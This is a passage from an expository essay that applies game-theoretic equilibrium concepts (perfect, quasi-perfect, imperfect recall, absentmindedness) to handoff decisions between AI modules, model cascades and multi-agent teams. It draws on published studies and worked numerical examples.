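Selten's trembles are also mistakes, but he used them to choose among equilibria and not to describe unreliable players. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of the theory, van Damme (2002) explains the construction. At each information set the player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε, and an unspecified mechanism then picks an action, giving every action some chance. If the player intends to take action c with probability s(c), and the mechanism picks c with probability σ(c), the player actually takes c with probability

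(1 − ε)s(c) + εσ(c).

For example, suppose B always intends to act well, ε is 0.2, and the mechanism chooses between the two actions at random. Then B acts well 90% of the time. Mistakes at different information sets are independent, even when the same player makes them.

A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such disturbed games as mistakes become rarer. Only one sequence of vanishing mistakes needs to lead to the equilibrium, so the theorist may choose which mistakes are more likely than others. The test applies to the agent form, so each choice must allow for mistakes at all other information sets, including those of the same original player.

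The stuck profile "keep control, act badly" fails this test. A occasionally hands off by mistake, so B's choice affects the payoff and B should intend to act well. B then rarely errs, which makes a handoff worth almost 2, so A should intend to hand off.

The last step works only because B's error rate goes to zero in Selten's limit. If B unavoidably errs 60% of the time, A should keep control, and this is an equilibrium of the disturbed game with that error rate. A developer with real modules should analyze the disturbed game with the modules' actual error rates, without taking the limit.

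A module also needs to plan for mistakes made by the modules before it. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) describes a problem that Koller and Pfeffer noticed in software for solving games. Suppose a program can guarantee itself $1 against a perfect opponent, but its opponent blunders and gives it a chance to win $10,000. A strategy that is "optimal" in the usual sense may still play for the $1, because it guarantees only what the program could get against perfect play. Similarly, a later module tuned only on flawless work from earlier modules may respond badly to flawed work.

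### Whether to count one's own later mistakes

Game theorists disagree about whether players should guard against their own future mistakes as well as those of others. In a perfect equilibrium, players guard against both. Van Damme proposed an alternative in 1984, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which they guard only against the mistakes of others.

*A Characterization of Quasi-Perfect Equilibria*, by Gatti, Gilli and Marchesi, states the condition that, at each information set, the player's action must be part of some plan that is optimal from there on, given that the other players may make mistakes. The player assumes that it will carry out the rest of its own plan correctly. If it has already made a mistake, it accounts for where that mistake has left it, but still expects to make no more.

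Unlike a naive planner, such a player predicts its later intentions correctly and ignores only the chance of failing to carry them out.

The main argument for ignoring one's own mistakes comes from games like one in van Damme's survey. A player can perform the last step of a task itself or leave it to someone else, and gets 1 if the step goes well and 0 if it goes badly. If the player expects to err 2% of the time and the other person 1%, it should leave the step to the other person, which gives an expected payoff of 0.99 instead of 0.98. This choice is part of a perfect equilibrium, because the two error rates can shrink to zero in the same proportion. But the choice is weakly dominated, because the player could instead perform the step correctly itself and get 1 whatever the other person would have done.

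*Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) uses a single-player game to argue against ignoring one's own mistakes. The player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or go on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfect equilibrium allows the player to go on, because the player expects to choose 1 later. Blume and Meier find this odd, since a player who can make mistakes gains nothing by going on and may end up with 0. Perfect equilibrium requires the player to take the 1 immediately.

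This second game is the running example with a good handoff worth only 1, so the threshold error rate is zero. If A and B are separate players, A should keep control under both definitions, because A has to account for another player's mistakes. If A and B are one player, quasi-perfect equilibrium allows A either to keep control or to hand off. The disagreement therefore matters for a modular system only when several modules count as one player. In the agent form, each player acts at a single information set and has no later mistakes of its own to ignore, so the two definitions agree.

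### Mertens' voting game

*Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) gives a more striking case against perfect equilibrium. Two players vote secretly on which of them will perform a task. Both get 1 if whoever performs the task does it correctly, and 0 otherwise. If they vote for the same player, that player performs it. If each votes for itself, a random draw decides, and the chosen player does not learn that there was a draw. If each votes for the other, an outsider who never fails performs the task.

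Let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 would get the task wrong. The chance of success is then:

| | Player 2 votes for itself | Player 2 votes for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 votes for itself | 1 − (e₁ + e₂)/2 | 1 − e₁ |
| Player 1 votes for player 2 | 1 − e₂ | 1 |

Under quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 1 treats e₁ as zero. Player 1 then does better by voting for itself if player 2 also votes for itself, and does equally well with either vote if player 2 votes for player 1. Player 2 reasons the same way, so each votes for itself.

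Under perfect equilibrium, both players use the same two error rates, and one rate must be at least as high as the other. If that rate is e₁, voting for player 2 is at least as good for player 1 in the first column and strictly better in the second. The second column always has some chance of occurring because votes can go wrong too, so player 1 votes for player 2. In every perfect equilibrium, then, at least one player votes for the other. Yet neither player would ever do worse by voting for itself and performing the task correctly.

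Mertens concluded that quasi-perfect equilibrium may be the better concept. Hansen and Lund (2021) explain in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* that it avoids the problem by letting players plan as if they could not make mistakes in the future.

With lasting errors, however, the votes that Mertens objected to give the better result. Suppose player 1 gets the task wrong 20% of the time and player 2 gets it wrong 10% of the time. Player 1 does better by voting for player 2, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 should then vote for player 1, because that brings in the outsider and raises the chance of success from 0.9 to 1. If both ignore their own errors and vote for themselves, the chance of success is only 0.85. Mertens' objection is convincing for players guaranteed to perform the task correctly if they try, but AI modules usually have no such guarantee.

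### A position between the two

Blume and Meier propose a concept that gives what they consider the right answer in both of the simpler games. Players allow for their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than mistakes by others. Formally, the probability of a player's own mistakes shrinks to zero while the probability of other players' mistakes stays fixed, and then the probability of other players' mistakes shrinks to zero too.

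Suppose a player expects others to err once in 100 times and itself once in 10,000. If it must choose who performs the last step, it performs the step itself because it is less likely to err. If it can take a payoff of 1 immediately or continue and try to get the same payoff later, it takes the payoff immediately because continuing carries a small risk of error.

Blume and Meier prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists in every finite game with perfect recall. It never uses a weakly dominated choice, whether one compares whole plans or single choices in the agent form. The drawback is that each of two players must believe the other is far more likely to make mistakes, and they cannot both be right. Blume and Meier suggest that the idea might suit groups of players who act for a larger organisation and trust one another more than they trust outsiders, but they leave this application to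 future research. The description could also fit the modules of one system.

In most games, the choice of definition makes no difference. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, by Pimienta and Shen (2010), proves that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. The disputed examples depend on exact ties, such as a payoff of 1 later being worth the same as a payoff of 1 now. Such ties almost never occur when payoffs are chosen at random, but AI developers often create them by scoring tasks as passed or failed. A correct answer then counts as 1 whether it comes from A or B.

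### Which assumption suits a module judging its successors

In *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games and Proper Equilibria*, Hillas (1996) distinguishes two interpretations of trembles. They may be real mistakes, which a player can make just as the others can. Or they may represent a player's uncertainty about what the others will do, in which case it makes little sense for the player to be uncertain about its own plans. Perfect equilibrium suits the first interpretation and quasi-perfect equilibrium suits the second.

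For modules based on language models, the first interpretation usually seems more appropriate. These models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If A hands off to a copy of itself, developers can measure the copy's error rate, and there is no special reason for A to treat it as zero. In the chain of twenty later modules, if A ignored its copies' errors, it would expect 2 from a handoff and get 0.24. The second interpretation is more suitable when A can ensure that the later step works, for instance because it is a fixed program that A has already tested.

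The size of an error matters too. Van Damme mentions Myerson's proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. If B behaved this way, A could give less weight to the risk of disaster. But a module can only avoid serious mistakes if it can identify them as serious, and B may have no information about, for example, which of a customer's files lack a backup. A developer should therefore estimate the rates of minor and serious errors separately.

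### SARSA and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning has had a version of this choice for decades. An agent in training sometimes takes random actions to explore. When estimating the value of a situation, it can either account for the random actions it will take later or ignore them.

The algorithm SARSA accounts for the mistakes an agent makes when it explores. After each step, it moves its estimate of the value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action the agent actually takes, even if that action is random. Q-learning instead uses the reward plus the estimated value of the best next action, as if the agent would never explore again.

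Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with a walk along a cliff. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from one bottom corner to the other. The squares between those corners are the cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time.

Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer path further away. SARSA gets better results during training because the Q-learning agent sometimes falls. One step in ten is random and one random step in four goes down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each square on the edge, or about 22% over ten such squares. If the agent gradually stops exploring, the path along the edge becomes safe, and both methods eventually learn it.

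So the right choice depends on whether the mistakes will continue after training. Suppose the seven later modules err 10% of the time only because they are exploring. An orchestrator that learned as SARSA does would value a handoff at 0.96 and keep control. If the developers then switched off exploration and stopped training, it would go on getting 1 when a handoff would be worth 2. An orchestrator that learned as Q-learning does, treating the later modules' choices as its own, would value a handoff at 2. That would be right after training, though the orchestrator would do slightly worse during training. If the later modules' errors are permanent, only the SARSA orchestrator is right. Developers who see an orchestrator keep control should check how much of the error it learned from was due to exploration.

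### Model cascades

The model cascade is a simple system with real errors and a real handoff decision. A small model that needs little compute handles each input first, and either answers or passes the input to a larger model that needs more. A deferral rule makes this choice. The most common one passes the input on when the first model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its best answer, is below a fixed level.

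This rule takes no account of the second model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what the best rule would be. For a given input, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second models answer correctly, and let c be the cost of using the second. The cascade should pass the input on when

p₂ − p₁ > c.

This is the handoff rule applied to one input at a time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, keeping control is worth p₁ and the second model's error rate is 1 − p₂, so the two conditions are the same.

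Suppose the first model is 40% likely to be right about one picture and 70% likely to be right about another. A rule that passes on any picture below 50% will pass on only the first. But if the second model is 10% likely to be right about the first picture and 99% likely to be right about the second, a better rule would keep the first and pass on the second, even with a penalty of 0.1 for passing a picture on.

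Confidence alone is enough if it ranks the inputs in the same order as the difference between the two models does. This happens, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where it can fail:

- The second model is a specialist, which is good at some inputs and bad at others.
- Some of the labels are random, so neither model can do better than chance on those inputs, and passing them on wastes money.
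- The inputs in use differ from those in training, and the two models cope with the change differently.

The test of the first situation used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The first model was trained on every category. The second, a larger model, was trained on all the dog pictures, which cover 119 categories, and on a varying share of the rest. Taking the second model's confidence into account brought little benefit when that model had seen all the other pictures, but the benefit was significant when it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, because the simple rule kept sending it pictures of things other than dogs.

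Checking the second model's confidence requires running it, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. The paper therefore trains a very small third network to predict from the first model's output whether the second would do better. For each training picture, the target can be 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. In all three situations, this learned rule gave higher accuracy for the same number of handoffs. But when the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and the small network learned the training set too closely and did worse on new pictures. If the second model's errors follow no pattern visible in the first model's output, the learned rule can do no better than confidence alone.

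The same ideas appear in newer systems. *EdgeWise* is a cascade in which the small first model decides whether to defer. The agents in *History Matters* come closer to the better rule because they rely on more than their own confidence.

### Measuring errors on the tasks that B receives

A module's average benchmark score can be a poor guide to e, because A does not hand off a random sample of tasks. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and B fails on 4% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. B's overall error rate is about 15%, far below the limit of one half. But if A does the easy tasks itself and hands off only the hard ones, B's error rate on the tasks it receives is 60%, and a handoff is worth 0.8.

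That still does not settle what A should do, because A may also do worse on the hard tasks. A should keep control if doing so is still worth 1 on a hard task, but hand off if it is worth only 0.5, even though B fails more often than not. Developers need to measure both modules' performance on the same tasks, and repeat the measurement when A's policy changes. If A began to hand off everything, B's error rate would drop from 60% to 15% without any improvement in B.

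B should also receive these tasks in the form in which A would send them. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, the executor correctly dated a song instead of a novel, so it would have passed a test of the executor alone. The error belonged to the handoff as a whole, and the handoff rule should use the error rate measured over the whole handoff.

### When delegation helped and when it hurt

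*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison so far. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, working either as single agents or in one of four kinds of team. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work among sub-agents and combines their results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task among themselves. A hybrid team does both. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their outputs together. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, all with the same tools and prompts and roughly the same total computation.

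The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change that teams brought:

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% (decentralised) |
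| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% (hybrid) |

The average over all teams and tasks was a loss of 0.3%, but results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70% for independent teams on PlanCraft, where an orchestrator would have done better to keep control. The researchers fixed each team's structure in advance, so the figures compare the results of keeping control and handing off but don't show how an orchestrator would choose between them.

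The two extremes differ mainly in how well the tasks divide. A financial question splits into parts that agents can study separately, such as regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The paper's measure of complexity is almost the same for the two sets of tasks (0.41 and 0.42), so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The large gains that the Kimi team reported from using agent swarms for wide web searches fit the same pattern.

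Equal computation makes the comparison fair, but it gives each agent in a team a smaller budget than the single agent, and messages use up part of that budget. Teams used between 58% more tokens (independent) and 515% more (hybrid) than a single agent. A developer willing to pay for more computation might see smaller losses on tasks like PlanCraft.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The handoff rule predicts the direction of this effect. With pass-or-fail scoring, the highest acceptable error rate for a handoff is 1 − k, which falls as the single agent improves. The rule does not predict the 45% figure, which is better treated as a warning than as a rule because the table contains exceptions on both sides. Decentralised teams helped on WorkBench, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and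 centralised teams did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where it succeeded 34% of the time.

The statistical model behind it picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but these came from the same six sets of tasks, so this doesn't test it on new kinds of work. It explains only 37% of the variation in performance, and a much simpler version that uses just the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%. Some of the measured differences are also tiny. On SWE-bench Verified, each of eight models attempted 20 tasks per arrangement, so the hybrid team's loss is about two tasks in 160.

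The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because a centralised team has an orchestrator that can check the sub-agents' work before using it. These numbers are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams had an average success rate of 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. Once the analysis took other features of the teams into account, error amplification did not significantly predict performance, but inefficient coordination on tasks with many tools did. In these experiments, inefficient coordination therefore seems to have mattered more than errors passing from one agent to the next.

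Kim and colleagues classified failures using a scheme by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. These fall into three groups: bad specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the work. Only some of these are mistakes by the module that receives the task. Improving that module would not help much if the earlier module's instructions were wrong or nobody checked the result.

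The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. On any fixed set of tasks, a team offers less improvement over a stronger single agent. But developers also give stronger models harder and longer tasks, on which a single agent may again often fail. The benefit of using a team could therefore grow or shrink, and the 2025 figures are weak evidence of which will happen.

More recent evidence on team size concerns token use. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Total token use kept rising as the team grew. These results help to estimate c, the cost of a handoff, but they do not show that eight agents produce the best software, because token use does not measure whether the applications worked.

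## Modules that cannot tell what happened before them

Module B may share A's goal, be well trained and rarely make accidental errors, yet still act badly because it lacks information about what earlier modules observed or did. Suppose requests come in ten equally common types. A observes each request's type, but a handoff does not pass the type to B. B has ten possible actions, one for each type. The right action is worth 2 and any other is worth 0, while A can finish any request itself for a value of 1. If A hands off every request, B picks the right action one time in ten, so a handoff is worth 0.2 on average.

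The best plan is for B to always take the action for one type, and for A to hand off only requests of that type. This earns 2 on a tenth of the requests and 1 on the rest, or 1.1 on average. The system would average 2 if B knew the type. A's low handoff rate is therefore correct, and more practice for B would not change it.

Missing information can also leave the system with a worse plan than necessary. Suppose one type makes up half of all requests, but B always takes the action that suits a type making up 1%. A hands off only that 1%, for an average of 1.01 when 1.5 is possible. Changing one module alone would not help, because B would fail on every request it receives if it switched to the common type, and would get the common requests wrong if A began handing them off.

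Game theorists say such a system has imperfect recall. The decision maker is the whole system, which has access to the type when A acts but no longer has it when B acts, although neither module has lost any information.

### Why AI systems forget

*Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that, although computers have reliable memories, developers often have good reasons to make AI agents forget, or to build them in ways that are well described as forgetting. One reason is privacy. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious mistake has to judge how good the human driver is, but the law may forbid it to store information about that person. In their 2026 benchmark paper, Tewolde and colleagues add the case of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be willing to reveal their HIV status only if the system deletes what it learns about unsuitable candidates.

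Copies of one agent can also lack one another's information. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones, each out of contact with the rest for a day. Another example is an agent that acts first in a simulated test and later in the real world, without access to what happened in the test.

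Trimming a language model's context should count too, although this is an inference from the definition. When the Kimi team let an agent discard its history because its context window was full, the agent lost information it had used for earlier choices. An executor that starts with an empty context similarly lacks the information its orchestrator used for earlier choices.

A system that cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on orders. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the example of an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it whether to fire. In the example with ten types, A could tell B which action to take, and B would not need to know the type. Forgetting does harm when the instructions are also incomplete or ambiguous, as when the executor in the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues dated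 a song instead of a novel.

### Two modules that must match

In the next example, A either does the first half of a task or leaves the whole task to B. B has no record of A's choice, and either continues as if the first half were finished or does the whole task. If A does the first half and B continues, the payoff is 1. If A leaves everything to B and B does it all, the payoff is 2, perhaps because the result is more consistent. Otherwise, the modules either do the first half twice, in conflicting ways, or don't do it at all, and the payoff is 0. "Left" means the choice that splits the task, and "right" means the choice that gives it all to B.

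| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses left | 1 | 0 |
| A chooses right | 0 | 2 |

*Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a game in which one player moves twice and forgets the first move. If a separate module makes each move, both modules should choose right. But both choosing left is a Nash equilibrium of the agent form, because a module that switched alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0.

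Subgame perfection does not rule this out. As in the variant of the running example where B starts work in parallel with A, B cannot tell its two decision points apart, so no part of the game after A's choice is a subgame. Subgame perfection therefore requires only that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The stricter tests also fail to rule out "both left". Suppose A intends to choose left but chooses right by mistake 5% of the time. B gets 0.95 on average from left and 0.1 from right, so it should still choose left. This holds whenever A errs less than a third of the time, and also with the roles reversed, so "both left" passes Selten's test with trembles. It is also a sequential equilibrium, since B correctly believes that A chose left. The EDT-Nash condition, which divides a module's possible gain by the probability of reaching it, makes no difference because B acts in every run.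 Piccione and Rubinstein found the same failure in their example of a forgotten first move.

This makes the fault harder to locate than in the running example, where a developer could test B alone and see it act badly. In the matching game, each module's choice is the best response to the other's. A developer who replaced B with a module that always chose right would reduce the payoff to 0. Both modules act every time, so lack of practice is not the cause either.

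The loss has no upper limit. If "both right" is worth 1,000 instead of 2, "both left" is still an equilibrium worth 1. But a larger prize also makes it less likely that training ends there. Let W be the payoff for "both right", and let x and y be the probabilities that A and B choose right. The expected payoff is

(1 − x)(1 − y) + Wxy.

Under the simple gradient ascent used earlier for the running example, x changes at a rate of (W + 1)y − 1 and y at a rate of (W + 1)x − 1. Their sum grows when x + y is above 2/(W + 1) and shrinks when it is below. With W = 2, this threshold is two thirds, so modules that start at 0.5 each learn to choose right, and modules that start at 0.3 each learn to choose left. With W = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.002, so a very large loss can occur only if the modules almost never choose right to begin with, for instance because developers trained them for an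 older arrangement in which left was correct.

### A limit on the loss

In some systems, no equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. Berker and colleagues show this with a method that economists and computer scientists use to measure how much a group loses when its members act separately. Take an ideal plan and compare it with any other plan. In the other plan, replace one module's choice with the ideal one and note the system's payoff. Undo the change, do the same for each of the other modules, and average the results. The system is (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the other plan is, this average is at least

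λ × (best possible payoff) − μ × (payoff of the other plan).

If the other plan is an equilibrium with payoff u, none of the single replacements can raise the payoff, so the average is at most u. It follows that u is at least λ × best − μu, and rearranging gives

u ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × best.

In the matching game with payoffs 1 and 2, the ideal plan is "both right". Replacing A's choice with right gives a payoff of 2y and replacing B's gives 2x, so the average is x + y. If λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, the average must be at least 1 − (1 − x − y + 3xy), or x + y − 3xy, which it always is. Every equilibrium therefore earns at least a quarter of the best payoff, or 0.5. The worst equilibrium actually earns a payoff of 2/3, when each module chooses right a third of the time. For a general W of at least 1, the same calculation guarantees only 1/(W + 2) of the best payoff, a share that approaches zero as W grows.

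The method gives a much better guarantee when modules contribute to a common pool with diminishing returns, so a contribution adds less the more the pool already contains. Berker and colleagues prove that such systems are (1, 1)-smooth under a slightly broader definition of smoothness, based on what each module adds to the payoff. The payoff at every equilibrium is therefore at least half of the best possible payoff.

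Parallel search seems to fit this description if the payoff is the number of different facts found. Suppose sources X and Y each hold ten facts, with no overlap, and source Z is empty. One sub-agent can search X or Y, and another can search X or Z. They find 20 facts if the first searches Y and the second searches X. If the first searches X and the second searches Z, they find only ten, and neither can find more by changing its choice alone. Ten is exactly half of 20, so the guarantee cannot be improved. The guarantee also suggests that forgetting is less dangerous for modules that gather material in parallel than for modules whose choices must fit together.

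### Copies that do not know their place in the chain

In a more extreme form of forgetting, a module cannot tell whether it has already acted. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, after an example about a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next. *Imperfect-Recall Games* uses a version in which the driver earns 6 by continuing twice and then exiting, and 0 otherwise.

Three copies of one model could face the same problem. They receive a task in turn, with the same prompt and no record of how many copies came before. Each can hand off or finish. The task needs two rounds of preparation, and nobody comes after the third copy, so the system earns 6 only if the first two copies hand off and the third finishes. Nothing distinguishes the copies, so each must hand off with the same probability c. The expected payoff is

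U = 6c²(1 − c).

The slope of the payoff is 12c − 18c², or 6c(2 − 3c), which is zero at c = 2/3. The payoff there is 6 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/9, or about 0.89. Copies that knew their positions would earn 6.

The best plan has to be random, because no copy finishes if they all always hand off, and the first copy stops the chain too early if they always finish. A developer who made these copies deterministic, for instance by having the model always pick its most probable next word, would guarantee a payoff of 0. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with the general result that a random plan can beat every fixed plan only under absentmindedness.

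Suppose every copy always finishes. The first copy then keeps control, and the system gets 0. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what a change in one copy implies about the others.

In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates a choice only by its causal effects, so a copy that considers handing off treats the other copies' behavior as fixed. If the other copies always finish, the next copy would still finish too early, and the payoff would still be 0. "Always finish" is therefore a CDT equilibrium.

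Evidential decision theory (EDT) also considers what a choice is evidence of. Since the copies are in identical situations, a copy that changes its policy should expect every copy in that information set to have made the same change. If they all hand off half the time, the payoff is 6 × ¼ × ½ = 0.75, so "always finish" is not an EDT equilibrium.

The best plan passes both tests, and every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium. The two tests differ only under absentmindedness, and the matching game has none, so "both left" passes both. If the system has a single information set, as the three copies do, only the best plans are EDT equilibria.

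A developer who changes the shared weights or prompt changes all copies at once, so the EDT calculation describes the result. The CDT calculation describes one copy departing from its usual policy in one run. Gradient methods also change all copies at once, but they can stop at "always finish" because the slope of U is zero when c is 0. A single handoff doesn't raise U, and two together are too rare to affect the slope.

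This stopping point is unstable, unlike "both left" in the matching game. At c = 0.01, the slope is about 0.12, which pushes c upwards. In practice, though, only about one run in 10,000 earns 6 at that value of c, so a training process that estimates the slope from a few thousand runs may not detect any benefit from handing off.

### The dispute over the absentminded driver

In the original example by Piccione and Rubinstein, the driver comes to two exits. The driver gets 0 for leaving at the first, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit.

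The trouble starts when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he should think there is a 60% chance that he is at the first. If he now chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, he expects

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He would like to exit twice as often as he planned, although his goals are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. The only plan that survives this kind of reconsideration is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 instead of 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein called the conflict a paradox.

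Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations before and during the trip differ but that this creates no inconsistency. They hold that the driver at one exit controls only what he does there, so he should take his conduct at the other exit as given. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

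In their response, Piccione and Rubinstein call this assumption plausible but not the only correct one. They ask why a driver should think that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to model the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may act first. In that game, one agent can always exit while the other always continues, which gives a payoff of 4 half the time and an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the original driver could never achieve this.

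Copies of a model could get a higher average payoff if their developers gave them different instructions. In the chain of three copies, suppose one always finishes, two always hand off, and the order is random. The one that finishes comes third in a third of the runs, so the average payoff is 2 instead of 0.89, even though no copy knows its position.

The two sides disagree about how a rational agent should reason in the middle of the trip, but both recommend following the original plan. Developers therefore have some reason to compute a plan in advance and have each copy carry it out. If copies made a new plan whenever they received control, they could end up with the driver's expected payoff of 1.19.

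### How hard it is to find the best plan

With perfect recall, a computer can find a single decision maker's best plan in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard, even in trees only four moves deep with two actions per information set and no absentmindedness. Finding an approximate answer is also hard. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether a system can reach a target payoff or must fall short of it by a fixed margin, for any margin below one eighth.

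Finding an equilibrium is easier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives these results for a single decision maker:

| Problem | With moderate precision | With very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| EDT equilibrium, few actions per information set | Efficient | PLS-complete |
| CDT equilibrium | Efficient | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems in which a search for local improvements always ends at a solution but may take very long. Researchers believe CLS problems are easier overall than PLS problems, and that neither class is as hard as NP-hard problems. If the number of actions is not limited, finding an EDT equilibrium can be hard even with moderate precision.

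The solution a developer can compute efficiently is therefore a CDT equilibrium, and "always finish" and "both left" both qualify. The developer also has no efficient way to find out how bad the result might be, because Berker and colleagues prove that estimating the worst equilibrium's payoff to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

A game between a forgetful system and an opponent may have no Nash equilibrium. In one example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side twice, forgets the first choice, and can score only if the two agree. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper can guess it. If she chooses at random both times, her choices differ in half of her attempts, and she would do better to pick the same side both times. Even games like this have a CDT equilibrium.

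### Regret matching and gradient descent on 61 problems

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested how well practical methods cope with these difficulties. They generated 61 problems of three kinds. In the first, an agent cannot tell a test from real deployment. In the second, an agent searches for suitable candidates and has to forget the unsuitable ones. The third kind is random trees, some with more than 20 million nodes.

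They compared gradient descent and its variants with regret matching. Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action at each information set, of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture of actions. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero at each step. AMSGrad, one of the gradient methods, adapts its step sizes.

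| | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | Regret matching | RM⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the best value found by any method | 44.3% | 60.7% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Converged within the limits | 72.1% | 98.4% | 83.6% | 90.2% |

Regret matching was often much faster than ordinary gradient descent. On a test-or-deployment problem with four million nodes, the regret-matching variant RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. However, AMSGrad converged most often, so regret matching was not faster than every gradient method. The comparison favored the gradient methods, because the researchers tried several settings for each (27 for AMSGrad) and kept the best, while regret matching has no settings to adjust.

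The differences in value matter more for the question of stuck modules, because a fast method may still stop at a poor plan. All these methods reached the same values on the test-or-deployment problems that the paper lists individually. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, gradient descent stopped at 0.55 and RM⁺ at 0.65, while Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the overall best plan, found one worth 0.69 before its time ran out. On another, with 35,000 nodes, gradient descent reached 0.95, RM⁺ 0.92 and Gurobi 1.00. Gurobi finished on only 28% of the problems, so for most of the larger ones nobody knows how far the results are from the best plan.

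The researchers also constructed examples in which both kinds of method stop at an arbitrarily bad plan, and others in which one kind fails and the other finds the best plan. Regret matching therefore makes a bad plan less likely but can still end at one. The problems are also small enough to store a separate probability for every action, which is impossible for language models. It is not yet known whether regret matching would help train modules based on neural networks.

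### When more memory makes things worse

Partly improving a module's memory can add a worse equilibrium, even under the EDT-Nash condition. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a player who cannot tell two decisions apart has one equilibrium, and a second, worse one appears once the player can distinguish them. A later section examines passing on more history, the obvious remedy for forgetting.

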